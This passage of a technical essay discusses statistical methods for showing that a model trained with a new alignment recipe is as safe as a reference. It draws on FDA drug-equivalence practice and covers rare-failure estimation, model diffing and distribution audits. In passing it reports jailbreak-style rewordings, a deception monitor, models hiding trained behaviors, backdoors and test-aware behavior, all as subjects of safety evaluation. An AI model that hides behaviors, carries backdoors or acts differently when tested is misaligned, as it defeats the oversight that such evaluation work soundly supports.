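If the candidate's true failure rate is a quarter higher than the reference's, ruling out a doubling takes roughly twice as many prompts as it would if the two rates were equal. The prompts also have to be separate draws from ordinary use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, but to only 90 prompts. Such a study can measure failure rates on those 90 prompts precisely and still miss a failure that occurs only on other prompts.

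Judge errors distort a comparison of rare failures more than a comparison of common ones. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. On 260,000 prompts, it will add about 260 false alarms to the reference's 26 real failures. A candidate that fails twice as often will have about 312 flagged answers against the reference's 286, so a doubling looks like a rise of 9 percent. People can reread the roughly 600 flagged answers to remove the false alarms, but they can't reread the other half a million to find failures the judge missed.

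Counting failures also gives them all equal weight. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of models' errors and found about 3,000 to 60,000 severe errors per million questions, depending on the model. The lower figure comes from about 12 severe errors in 4,000 answers, so its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1,700 to 5,200. The paper also fits a curve to the severities, but warns that the curve is not calibrated for extrapolating to worse errors. A developer who cares about severe failures therefore has to count them as a separate endpoint, and will need 26 severe failures for that comparison as well.

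### The limits on diabetes drugs

Drug companies have the same problem with rare side effects. The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials covers evidence that a drug works, and the agency handles safety separately. The FDA set its most explicit margins for a harm in a 2008 policy on diabetes drugs.

Companies had won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar, in trials too small to reveal a moderate rise in heart attacks. In 2007 an analysis of many such trials linked one of the drugs, rosiglitazone, to heart attacks. The FDA responded with a two-stage limit on the ratio of cardiovascular risk with a new drug to risk in a control group. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but had to run another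 trial to show that it was below 1.3.

If the drug is harmless and the company wants a 90 percent chance of passing, the first stage requires about 122 heart attacks, strokes and similar events across both groups, and the second requires about 611 in total. Splitting the test into stages let patients have a drug while the company recorded the other 489 events.

The large trials that followed found no increase in heart attacks and strokes for the drugs the FDA had approved under the policy, and several found a decrease. One trial, of saxagliptin, found more hospital admissions for heart failure, which its main endpoint did not include. In 2020 the FDA withdrew the policy and proposed instead that companies collect at least 4,000 patient-years of general safety data, with enough older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

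Staged margins suit language models better than drugs in some ways. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and the reference fails on one in 10,000. After tests rule out a doubling of the failure rate, the developer could send a random tenth of requests to the candidate and compare them with another random tenth sent to the reference. If the models were equally good, each would fail about 100 times a day, so collecting 250 failures from each would take two and a half days. If the candidate did fail twice as often despite the tests, users would see about 250 extra failures in that time, and the developer could then switch everyone back at once. The developer has to decide in advance when to look at the results, because checking every day gives a bad candidate several chances to pass.

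A staged release works only if the developer can detect the failures. If a monitor misses half of them in both models, the ratio of the two failure rates will still be about right. But a new recipe may change what failures look like, so that the monitor misses more of the candidate's. No one should measure the rate of failures that could kill many people by releasing a model to the public. Staging also doesn't help if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can keep a copy after the developer withdraws it.

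### Estimating rates too small to count

A developer with access to a model's probabilities can get more information from each answer. One method is importance sampling: draw answers from an unsafe version $q$ of the model, in which failures are common, and give each failure a weight that corrects for this. With $k$ answers $x_i$ to the same prompt, and $h(x_i)=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

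$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

If 200 of 500 answers sampled from $q$ are harmful, and each harmful one is 4,000 times more likely under $q$ than under the real model, the real model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.4 divided by 4,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations. Their estimates of the chance of a harmful answer matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But each estimate applies to a single prompt, and small changes in wording could change it greatly. A plain rewording of one harmful request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

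Importance sampling also fails if the unsafe version rarely produces the real model's failures. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, none of the real model's failing programs appeared among the failures they sampled from an unsafe version, and the estimate was about 77 times too low.

Liu and colleagues avoid the unsafe version by generating many answers in parallel from the real model, pausing at intervals, and copying the partial answers that seem likely to fail while dropping some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look dangerous and together carry 2 percent of the probability. The method can replace them with 50 copies that each carry 0.04 percent. If 5 of the copies fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.2 percent. A poor guess about which answers look dangerous makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

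*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests methods for estimating the rates of still rarer events, using a benchmark from 2024. The task is to estimate how often a small model's top choice for the next token, over random inputs, is one particular token. The true rates, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, come from running each model on more than four billion inputs. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Another existing method, which recombines parts of the model's activations, overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method gave estimates that were less biased but varied more.

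Both kinds of error could make two models look equivalent when they aren't. Two estimates of zero look equal even if the true rates differ. A method that overestimates the lower failure rate more than the higher one will make the safer model look closer to the other model than it is.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Those methods estimate risk on prompts that the developer already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast the risk from prompts that will arrive later. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one answer to it shows the bad behavior, and convert it to a score:

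$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory suggests that $\log S(\psi)$ is often close to a straight line for the highest scores. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of about 0.2 percent for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 percent for the riskiest in 100,000.

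Jones and colleagues used results from 900 prompts seeking instructions for dangerous substances to forecast risks across 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a warning but too coarse to rule out a doubling of risk. They also used the forecasts to pick the better of two models that write test prompts at different prices. These picks were correct 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more frequent winner. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the picks were correct 79 percent of the time.

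The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that are riskiest in use, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest chance of an answer that opens with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. Such errors may not cancel when a developer compares two models, because they depend partly on the shape of each model's tail, which a new recipe can change. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models to have tails that are easy to forecast. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but it would add a step to the recipe that the developer is trying to make cheaper.

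### Amplifying the difference between two models

A developer who compares two models can also exaggerate whatever distinguishes them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Given a model before and after some training, it samples from

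$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's chance by $(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$ and then rescales. If training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, amplification with $\alpha=1$ raises it to about one in 100.

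Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With $\alpha=0.3$, the rate rose to 1 in 30, so a few hundred answers were enough to reveal the problem. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a related method helped uncover behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained models to have but not admit.

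To compare recipes, a developer could use the reference as the "before" model and the candidate as the "after" model, then swap them to find what the reference does more often. The two models have to use the same tokens, which they will if they share a starting model. This method won't amplify a failure that is equally common in both models, but it doesn't need to for a claim of equivalence.

Goodfire points out that finding a difference between two models does not measure its size. The models' amplified failure rates also can't be used in place of their ordinary rates. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) used a similar technique to make models misbehave, then counted how many ordinary answers it took to find one that was as bad. Two cases with similar gaps between the ordinary and amplified scores took 63 and 898 answers.

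Two groups have tried to estimate the real rate from the amplified one. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses. As the share of the original model rose, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line, which they extended to estimate the rate for the original model alone. The reduction in rollouts of up to 30 times applies to sorting prompts into those that the model never answers in 100,000 tries and those that it sometimes does, which is easier than estimating the rate.

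A reader of the post pointed out how the line can mislead. Suppose the original model uses one insult against users once in 100,000 answers and another once in a million, while the unsafe version uses only the second. The extrapolation will find the second insult and miss the first, even though the original model uses the first ten times as often.

Reichherzer and colleagues need only one amplified setting, because they can also estimate the line's slope from the probabilities of the failing answers. With 1,024 graded answers per setting, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. The worst estimate was off by a factor of about eight. All the tests used short pieces of code and one 8-billion-parameter model.

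The method has a weakness for comparisons that isn't apparent from the individual estimates. The fine-tuned model and the model it came from lie one unit apart on the same line, so the estimated ratio of their failure rates is $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the slope at the amplified setting. If the line bends between the amplified setting and the real models, the ratio will be wrong. The method also gives a result only when $s$ is positive, meaning that fine-tuning seems to have made the failure rarer. A developer who wants to know whether a candidate is worse than its reference would have to run the method in both directions.

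### Ordinary users and attackers

All these rates are averages over some source of prompts, but a model's safety against an attacker depends on how hard it is for the attacker to find a prompt on which the model fails.

Developers often compare models' resistance to attack using a fixed set of known attacks. Suppose both models fail on 5 of 200. Attackers developed these attacks against particular models, perhaps including the reference, and the reference's developer may since have trained it to resist them. The equal scores therefore don't show how quickly someone could find a new attack on the candidate. With a week to attack each model, the same team might get harmful help with 20 of 100 new goals from the reference and 60 from the candidate.

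In a better comparison, attackers spend equal effort on both models. Let $A(k)$ be the share of harmful goals they achieve with effort $k$, measured for example in queries or hours of work. The developer chooses levels of effort in advance, such as an hour for a curious user and a week for an expert, and compares $A(k)$ for the two models at each level.

Angell and colleagues' data include a simple version, in which the only effort is asking again. They put 313 harmful requests to several models. When each model gave its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them and Qwen to 64 percent. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, because a judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would alone produce a figure of 63 percent.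 Even so, models with the same rate of harmful answers on the first try may still differ after thousands of tries.

Human attackers must not be able to use what they learn on one model against the other. Randomly assigning attackers to models prevents this, and it helps if they don't know which model they have. The sample size is the number of independent attempts, however many queries each one takes. If attackers succeed 30 percent of the time against both models, ruling out a 10-point rise with 80 percent power takes about 260 attempts per model. At a day per attempt, testing both models takes 520 days of skilled work. Automated attackers are much cheaper, but they may miss what a person would find.

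Even a large study of this kind covers only the attackers and budgets it includes. It cannot establish the worst case over all possible prompts, because not finding a failure does not prove that none exists.

### What a developer can afford to show

Counting failures directly is practical for rates down to about one in 10,000. Developers already run tests of nearly this size. Reichherzer and colleagues note that OpenAI applied a deception monitor to o1's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and that the monitor flagged 0.17 percent of them. If the flags were correct, 170 flagged answers from each of two models would give a developer an 80 percent chance of ruling out a rise of about 31 percent in the deception rate. For a rarer failure, the result might read: "On 260,000 ordinary requests each, the candidate failed 27 times and the reference 26 (ratio 1.04, 90 percent interval 0.66 to 1.63)."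 This would rule out a doubling of the failure rate, provided that neither model behaved differently because it recognized the test.

When the failure rate is one in a million, a large company could still pay to count failures directly, but most researchers could not. Those researchers can use the estimation methods to look for a tenfold or hundredfold difference in failure rates on prompts they already have. None of these methods has been accurate enough on realistic tasks to show that two models' failure rates are within a factor of two of each other.

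For failures that must essentially never happen, such as giving real help with a weapon of mass destruction, a developer cannot afford enough testing to show equivalence. If a model has no failures on 260,000 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 87,000. The developer can report that upper limit, the effort that attackers spent without success, and the safeguards outside the model that would still work if the candidate turned out to be worse.

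## Could the whole output distributions be compared instead?

Every test so far requires someone to decide what to count. A developer who forgets to test for flattery won't learn that the candidate flatters users more than the reference does. Comparing the two models' whole output distributions seems to avoid this problem, because a model's distribution covers everything it might do, including behaviors that nobody thought to test.

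### One distance for every endpoint

For a given prompt, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the reference gives answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the candidate does. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Suppose only three answers are possible. The reference gives them 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and the candidate 60, 25 and 15 percent. The gaps are 10, 5 and 5 points, and half their sum is 10 points, so the distance is 0.10. This is also the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

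A yes-or-no endpoint sorts the answers into two groups, so moving 10 percent of the probability can change either group's total by at most 10 percentage points. If only the third answer counts as a failure, the failure rate rises by 5 points. If the second and third both count, it rises by 10, the maximum. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that this limit holds in general, even when the sorting is random, so it also covers the verdicts of an inconsistent judge.

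A limit on the distance between the two models' output distributions therefore limits how much the models can differ on every yes-or-no endpoint on the tested prompts, which no list of endpoints can do.

The guarantee is weak for rare failures. A distance of 0.001 allows a failure rate to rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Ruling out a doubling of that rate would require a distance below one in a million. The distance is also usually an average over prompts. An average of 0.001 over 1,000 prompts could come from a distance of 1 on a single prompt, meaning the two models never give the same answer to it.

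### Small differences per token add up

Researchers more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also serves as the penalty in RLHF:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The unit is the nat. KL is convenient for text because the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on total variation:

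$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Suppose that two models differ by only 0.001 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer this adds up to 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$$

An endpoint could then differ by up to 50 points, so the bound is too loose to be useful. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 point, the models would have to be within 0.0000004 nats per token of each other.

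The inequality's bound is fairly close to the true distance. If many small differences accumulate independently, a total of 0.5 nats corresponds to a true distance of about 0.38. Two models that are nearly identical at each token therefore give noticeably different long answers, but most of the difference may be in wording that no user cares about.

KL also depends on which model comes first. The usual version averages over the reference's answers, so it is barely affected by behavior that only the candidate shows. A failure rate that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand can add as little as 0.001 nats to this version. Averaging over the candidate's answers instead would give at least 0.006 nats.

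### Is this the same model?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to help customers who use a model through an API, a connection to a company's servers. The company may have quantized the model to save money without telling anyone. The customer can't inspect the weights but can collect answers and compare them with answers from the original model:

1. The auditor takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and collects about ten continuations of each from both the API and the original weights.
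2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. If the API runs the original model, an answer from the API should match one from the original about as often as two answers from the same source match each other. The test adds up the average match within each source and subtracts twice the average match between them. The result estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
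4. To see how large this number can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates it.

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked versions of five models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text). The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

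Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service failed only if its answers differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit original. The audit needed no correction for multiple testing because both tests had to reject, as in TOST. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

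The test can miss a complete change of meaning because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model answers "take aspirin" half the time and "avoid bleach" the other half, while another splits its answers equally between "take bleach" and "avoid aspirin". Each word appears at each position equally often in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the two models never give the same answer.

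The test suits a customer who wants to know whether a supplier is running the right model. It is less useful for judging a cheaper alignment recipe, which is certain to change the distribution. If the test can often detect 42 steps of fine-tuning from 250 answers, a model from a different recipe will almost always fail it, however good the model is.

### Betting on a difference

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare the distributions of a behavior score, such as how toxic each answer is, and allow for a tolerance $\epsilon$. Their test works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the models differ. After each prompt, the wealth becomes

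$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the scores of the two models' answers, and $\phi$ is a small neural network that places the bets. The network is trained only on earlier prompts, so it never bets on results it was trained on. The test reports a shift if the wealth reaches 20. If the two distributions of scores are identical, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. If the bets earn 3 percent per prompt, the wealth reaches 20 after about 100 prompts.

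The factor $e^{\epsilon}$ reduces the payout of every bet enough to cancel the profit from any difference up to $\epsilon$, so the gambler can get rich only if the difference is larger. The auditor can also check the gambler's wealth after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero and fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least-changed versions almost 80 percent of the time. When they compared a model with itself, the test raised a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time.

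They then had to choose a tolerance. For toxicity, they used 0.0038, the distance Llama 3 8B moved when they changed only its sampling settings. With that tolerance, the test detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic model was one trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less, which they had included for comparison.

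For translation, they set the tolerance to the change caused by adding a few examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a much better translator, in nearly every run after only 100 samples. Both tolerances are a bit like reference scaling for highly variable drugs, since they are based on changes that users already encounter rather than on how much a difference would harm them.

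Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers. The test also pools the scores from all prompts. If the reference is toxic on questions about politics and polite on questions about religion, and the candidate swaps the two score distributions, the pooled distribution stays the same and the test detects no difference.

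### Reversing the burden of proof

Both tests have the same flaw as the FDA's 1972 test. They assume the models are the same, or close enough, until the data show otherwise. Twenty of the services Gao and colleagues audited passed, but this doesn't prove they ran the original models, especially since the test was less powerful in the audit than in most of the simulations.

For a claim of equivalence, the developer needs to reverse the hypotheses. If $D$ is the true distance and $d$ the largest acceptable one,

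$$H_0:\ D\ge d \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ D<d$$

The developer calculates a 95 percent upper limit for the distance and claims equivalence only if that limit is below $d$. This is harder than showing that the models differ, because the developer has to rule out every betting strategy that might be profitable, while a gambler needs to find only one that is.

Whole distributions can be compared for a single behavior score, such as toxicity. The developer plots a curve for each model showing the share of answers that score below each possible value. With 10,000 answers from each model, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that the largest observed gap between the curves is within about 3 percentage points of the true largest gap, with 95 percent confidence. If the largest observed gap is 1 point, the developer can claim that the models' rates of toxic answers differ by at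 most 4 points, whatever score cutoff defines a toxic answer.

The developer could also calculate an upper limit for Gao and colleagues' distance. But a small value would only show that the models use similar tokens at similar positions, and this is also true of the two models that disagree about bleach.

### Why closeness costs more to show than difference

Theorists have worked out how many samples a guarantee for the whole distribution takes in the worst case when there are $n$ possible outcomes. The table leaves out constant factors, and "far" means some fixed distance, such as 0.25.

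| What the test has to tell apart | Samples grow like | For a million outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| equal or far, with the reference's probabilities known | $\sqrt n$ | 1,000 |
| equal or far, with only samples from both models | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| close or far | $n/\log n$ | 72,000 |

Testing whether two distributions are equal takes relatively few samples because the auditor can compare how often answers repeat. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, answers start to repeat long before the auditor has seen most of the possible ones. If the distributions are equal, repeats should be as common between the two models as within each one. Comparing repeats no longer works once the test has to tolerate small differences, because a harmless difference in a few common answers can affect the repeats as much as a large difference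 spread over many rare ones. The auditor then has to learn about almost the whole distribution.

All of these sample sizes are impractical for text. If an answer is 50 tokens long and each token has only two plausible values, a single prompt has about $10^{15}$ possible answers. Distinguishing equal distributions from ones that are far apart would then take roughly 10 billion samples, and distinguishing close distributions from ones that are far apart would take about 30 trillion. Gao and colleagues needed only ten samples because their test is designed to detect one simple kind of difference, which quantization and fine-tuning tend to produce. It is not guaranteed to detect other kinds.

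The developer could instead reduce the number of outcomes, for example by sorting answers into refusals, harmful answers and everything else. A few thousand samples are enough for three outcomes, but choosing the categories is still choosing an endpoint.

A developer who can read both models' token probabilities has a much easier task. They can sample an answer from the reference, run both models over it, and multiply the token probabilities to get the exact chance that each model would give that answer. The total variation distance is an average of such results:

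$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right)\right]$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so the precision depends on the number of samples, not on the number of possible answers. With 10,000 sampled answers, a 95 percent upper limit is about 0.012 above the observed average. The two models should use the same tokens, and the probabilities have to reflect the sampling settings users will get.

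The developer can therefore measure the distance, but the result will usually be large. Qamar and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model called Teuken to 4 bits and tested it on questions about everyday physics. Its accuracy fell only from 68.9 to 68.7 percent, but the total variation distance for the first token after the prompt was 0.56. So a large distance does not show that any endpoint has changed much, although a small one would guarantee small differences on every endpoint.

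### From divergence to changed tokens

Felicio studied what a given divergence means for a model's choices, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Each copy read the same text as its original, and at every position Felicio recorded the divergence and whether the two models' most likely next token differed. (This is not the same as a flip between a right and a wrong answer, since the new token may be just as good.)

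The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation distance per token. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95 percent of the copies. So at an average distance of 0.04, about 4 percent of the most likely tokens had changed.

KL does not convert as simply into a share of changed tokens. For a given model and collection of text, that share grows roughly with the square root of KL, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A KL of 0.01 nats per token could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 percent of the tokens had changed.

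Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose that in one text every token has a KL of 0.01, while in another a quarter of the tokens have 0.04 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01. The number of changed tokens depends on the square root of the KL at each position, which averages 0.1 in the first text and 0.05 in the second, so the second has about half as many changes. In solutions to math problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose the divergence is spread more evenly.

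A lower KL in one report than in another doesn't always mean that fewer tokens changed. When two copies came from different models and texts, and their shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10 percent, the copy with the lower KL had changed more tokens in 10.8 percent of cases. The copy with the lower total variation had changed more tokens in 1.3 percent of cases. When both copies came from the same model and text, ranking them by KL was almost never wrong.

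Even an accurate count of changed tokens doesn't measure how much the changes matter. Felicio pruned a small Gemma model in two ways that gave the same KL on math problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Felicio did not test fine-tuning or distillation, which would probably behave differently. Total variation and changed tokens are nearly equal only if compression disturbs a model's choices much as random noise would. Alignment training deliberately changes particular choices, such as whether a reply to a dangerous request opens by agreeing or declining. Changing that one token can change the whole answer, so it can matter more than a hundred changes elsewhere that may only swap synonyms.

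### When laboratory tests can replace a trial

Drug regulators have recently come to rely more on this kind of detailed measurement for biosimilars. In October 2025 the FDA published a draft, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), that would let many manufacturers skip the trial comparing how well the two products work in patients. The agency wrote in its notice for the draft that laboratory comparison is "generally more sensitive" than such a trial. These trials take one to three years and cost $24 million on average, according to an FDA analysis cited in *The Tests They Are A-Changing* (Koblitz, 2025).

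A trial could be the less sensitive test. Suppose a copy is 10 percent less potent than the original, and this lowers the share of patients who respond from 60 to 59 percent. A trial would need about 38,000 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, whereas a good laboratory assay could measure the lost potency directly.

The document is not binding, and in March 2026 the FDA's website still marked it as a draft, "not for implementation". That month the agency withdrew its 2015 guidance on the subject as out of date (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements*). The change was still in progress in August, according to *美, 바이오시밀러 '비교임상' 부담 낮춘다···"시장 진입 확대"* (안, 2026), a Korean news report from a conference where the head of the FDA's biosimilars office spoke.

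The draft recommends that manufacturers consider skipping the trial under three conditions:

- Both products come from cloned cell lines, are highly purified, and can be analyzed thoroughly.
- Scientists generally understand how the reference product's measurable properties relate to its effect in patients, and the laboratory tests cover those properties.
- A study of the drug's levels in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

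The manufacturer still has to compare those levels and check for unwanted immune reactions.

A language model is in some ways easier to analyze than any protein, because the developer has every weight and can calculate the exact probability of any answer. The developer can also compare the models' outputs on real users' prompts, which is the rough counterpart of measuring drug levels. Distribution tests are sensitive enough that 250 answers can reveal a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

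Models fail the second condition, because nobody knows in general how a divergence of a given size affects helpfulness, honesty or refusals. Felicio's two pruned models had the same divergence but very different accuracy. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou likewise found that compressing a model's cache could weaken its refusals while barely changing its perplexity.

Drug companies disagree about how far the FDA's reasoning extends. *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that makers of biosimilars want laboratory comparison to become the default. PhRMA, which represents the makers of original drugs and would lose from easier competition, argues that the evidence comes from a limited set of well-understood proteins. It wants trials to remain an option for products whose mechanism is unknown or poorly understood, a description that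 fits a new alignment recipe quite well.

A developer doesn't need this understanding if the total variation distance between the two models' whole answers is below the margin, because the difference on every yes-or-no endpoint must then be below the margin too. This might happen with a lightly quantized model that gives one-word answers, but it is very unlikely when a model trained with a new recipe writes several paragraphs.

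For other models, researchers would need the kind of experience the FDA gained by reviewing biosimilars, 86 of which it had approved by January 2026. They could measure the divergence between many pairs of models from different alignment recipes, test the same pairs fully for helpfulness and safety, and check whether the divergence predicts the test results on pairs they had set aside. Until someone does this, a developer can use the divergence to find prompts on which two models differ and then read the answers, but still has to test the endpoints directly.

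## Would the study have detected a difference?

If the questions in a direct test of the endpoints are too easy, or the grading is too lenient, almost any two models will look alike. The developer will then find equivalence whether or not it exists, and the confidence interval will not reveal the problem. Regulators call a study's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity.

Careless work, like a judge's random errors, makes it harder to show that a new model is better than the reference and easier to show that it is equivalent. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial whose randomization goes so wrong that half of each group takes the new drug and half takes the old one. The two groups will do about equally well however different the drugs are, so the trial will very likely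 "show" non-inferiority.

A misconfigured server could do the same to a comparison of models. If it sends a quarter of each model's requests to the other model, the measured difference is half the true one. If it sends half, the difference disappears. The EMA warns that even faults that favor neither drug can bias a trial toward equivalence, and that doubts about assay sensitivity may make the result impossible to interpret.

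### How a test loses a difference

Easy prompts are probably the most common reason a study misses a difference. Suppose the reference answers 80 percent of hard questions correctly and the candidate 60 percent, while both always get easy questions right. On a benchmark with 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, they score 98 and 96 percent, so the 20-point gap on hard questions becomes a 2-point gap overall. Questions that are too hard also hide differences. A pruned Llama model lost only 10 points on GPQA Diamond because the original barely beat guessing.

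Lenient grading also shrinks differences. If a grader accepts half of all wrong answers, a 10-point gap in correctness becomes a 5-point gap in scores.

Missing outputs are easier to overlook. Suppose the two models' true success rates are 90 and 80 percent, but server errors lose a fifth of each model's answers. If the developer scores every missing answer at the average of the two rates, 85 percent, the models' scores become 89 and 81 percent, and the difference falls from 10 points to 8. The EMA says that companies should not fill in both groups' missing data the same way in the main analysis of an equivalence trial.

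These losses multiply. If the models differ by 20 points on hard questions, a fifth of the questions are hard, the grader accepts half of the wrong answers, and the developer fills in a tenth of the outputs this way, the measured gap is

$$20 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

With a 3-point margin, the candidate passes if the study is large enough.

An endpoint can also be too coarse to detect a difference. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared 60 pairs of coding agents that solved nearly the same share of tasks. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as how many actions they took and how often they ran tests. If the agents had worked the same way and the measures were independent, about two of the 60 pairs would have differed this way by chance. Many of these differences may not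 matter to users, but comparing solve rates alone would have missed any that do.

Yes-or-no questions can hide changes in the same way. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, examined a Llama model in which they had rewritten ten facts. A personality test that measures only whether a model would answer "yes" or "no" showed almost no change. When the model wrote full answers to the same material, it often digressed about Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the rewritten facts concerned places such as Tirana.

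The EMA lets companies run an equivalence trial in patients for whom a difference would be easier to see. It usually accepts a group in which the reference drug is known to work especially well, with a margin based on the broader population. Similarly, a developer can choose the prompts on which the reference model most clearly beats the starting model, keep the margin set for ordinary prompts, and then collect new answers from all the models.

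### Three controls

In a drug trial with a placebo group, the company can check assay sensitivity directly, because the reference drug should beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If there is no placebo group, the EMA expects the company to compare the reference drug's results, the patients and the missing data with those of earlier trials, but this is weaker evidence. For language models, the starting model serves as the placebo. If the reference model usually beats it by 25 points and now beats it by 6, something is wrong with the test.

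A starting-model group also protects against what Schumi and Wittes call "biocreep", in which small losses add up from one reference to the next until the reference is no better than a placebo.

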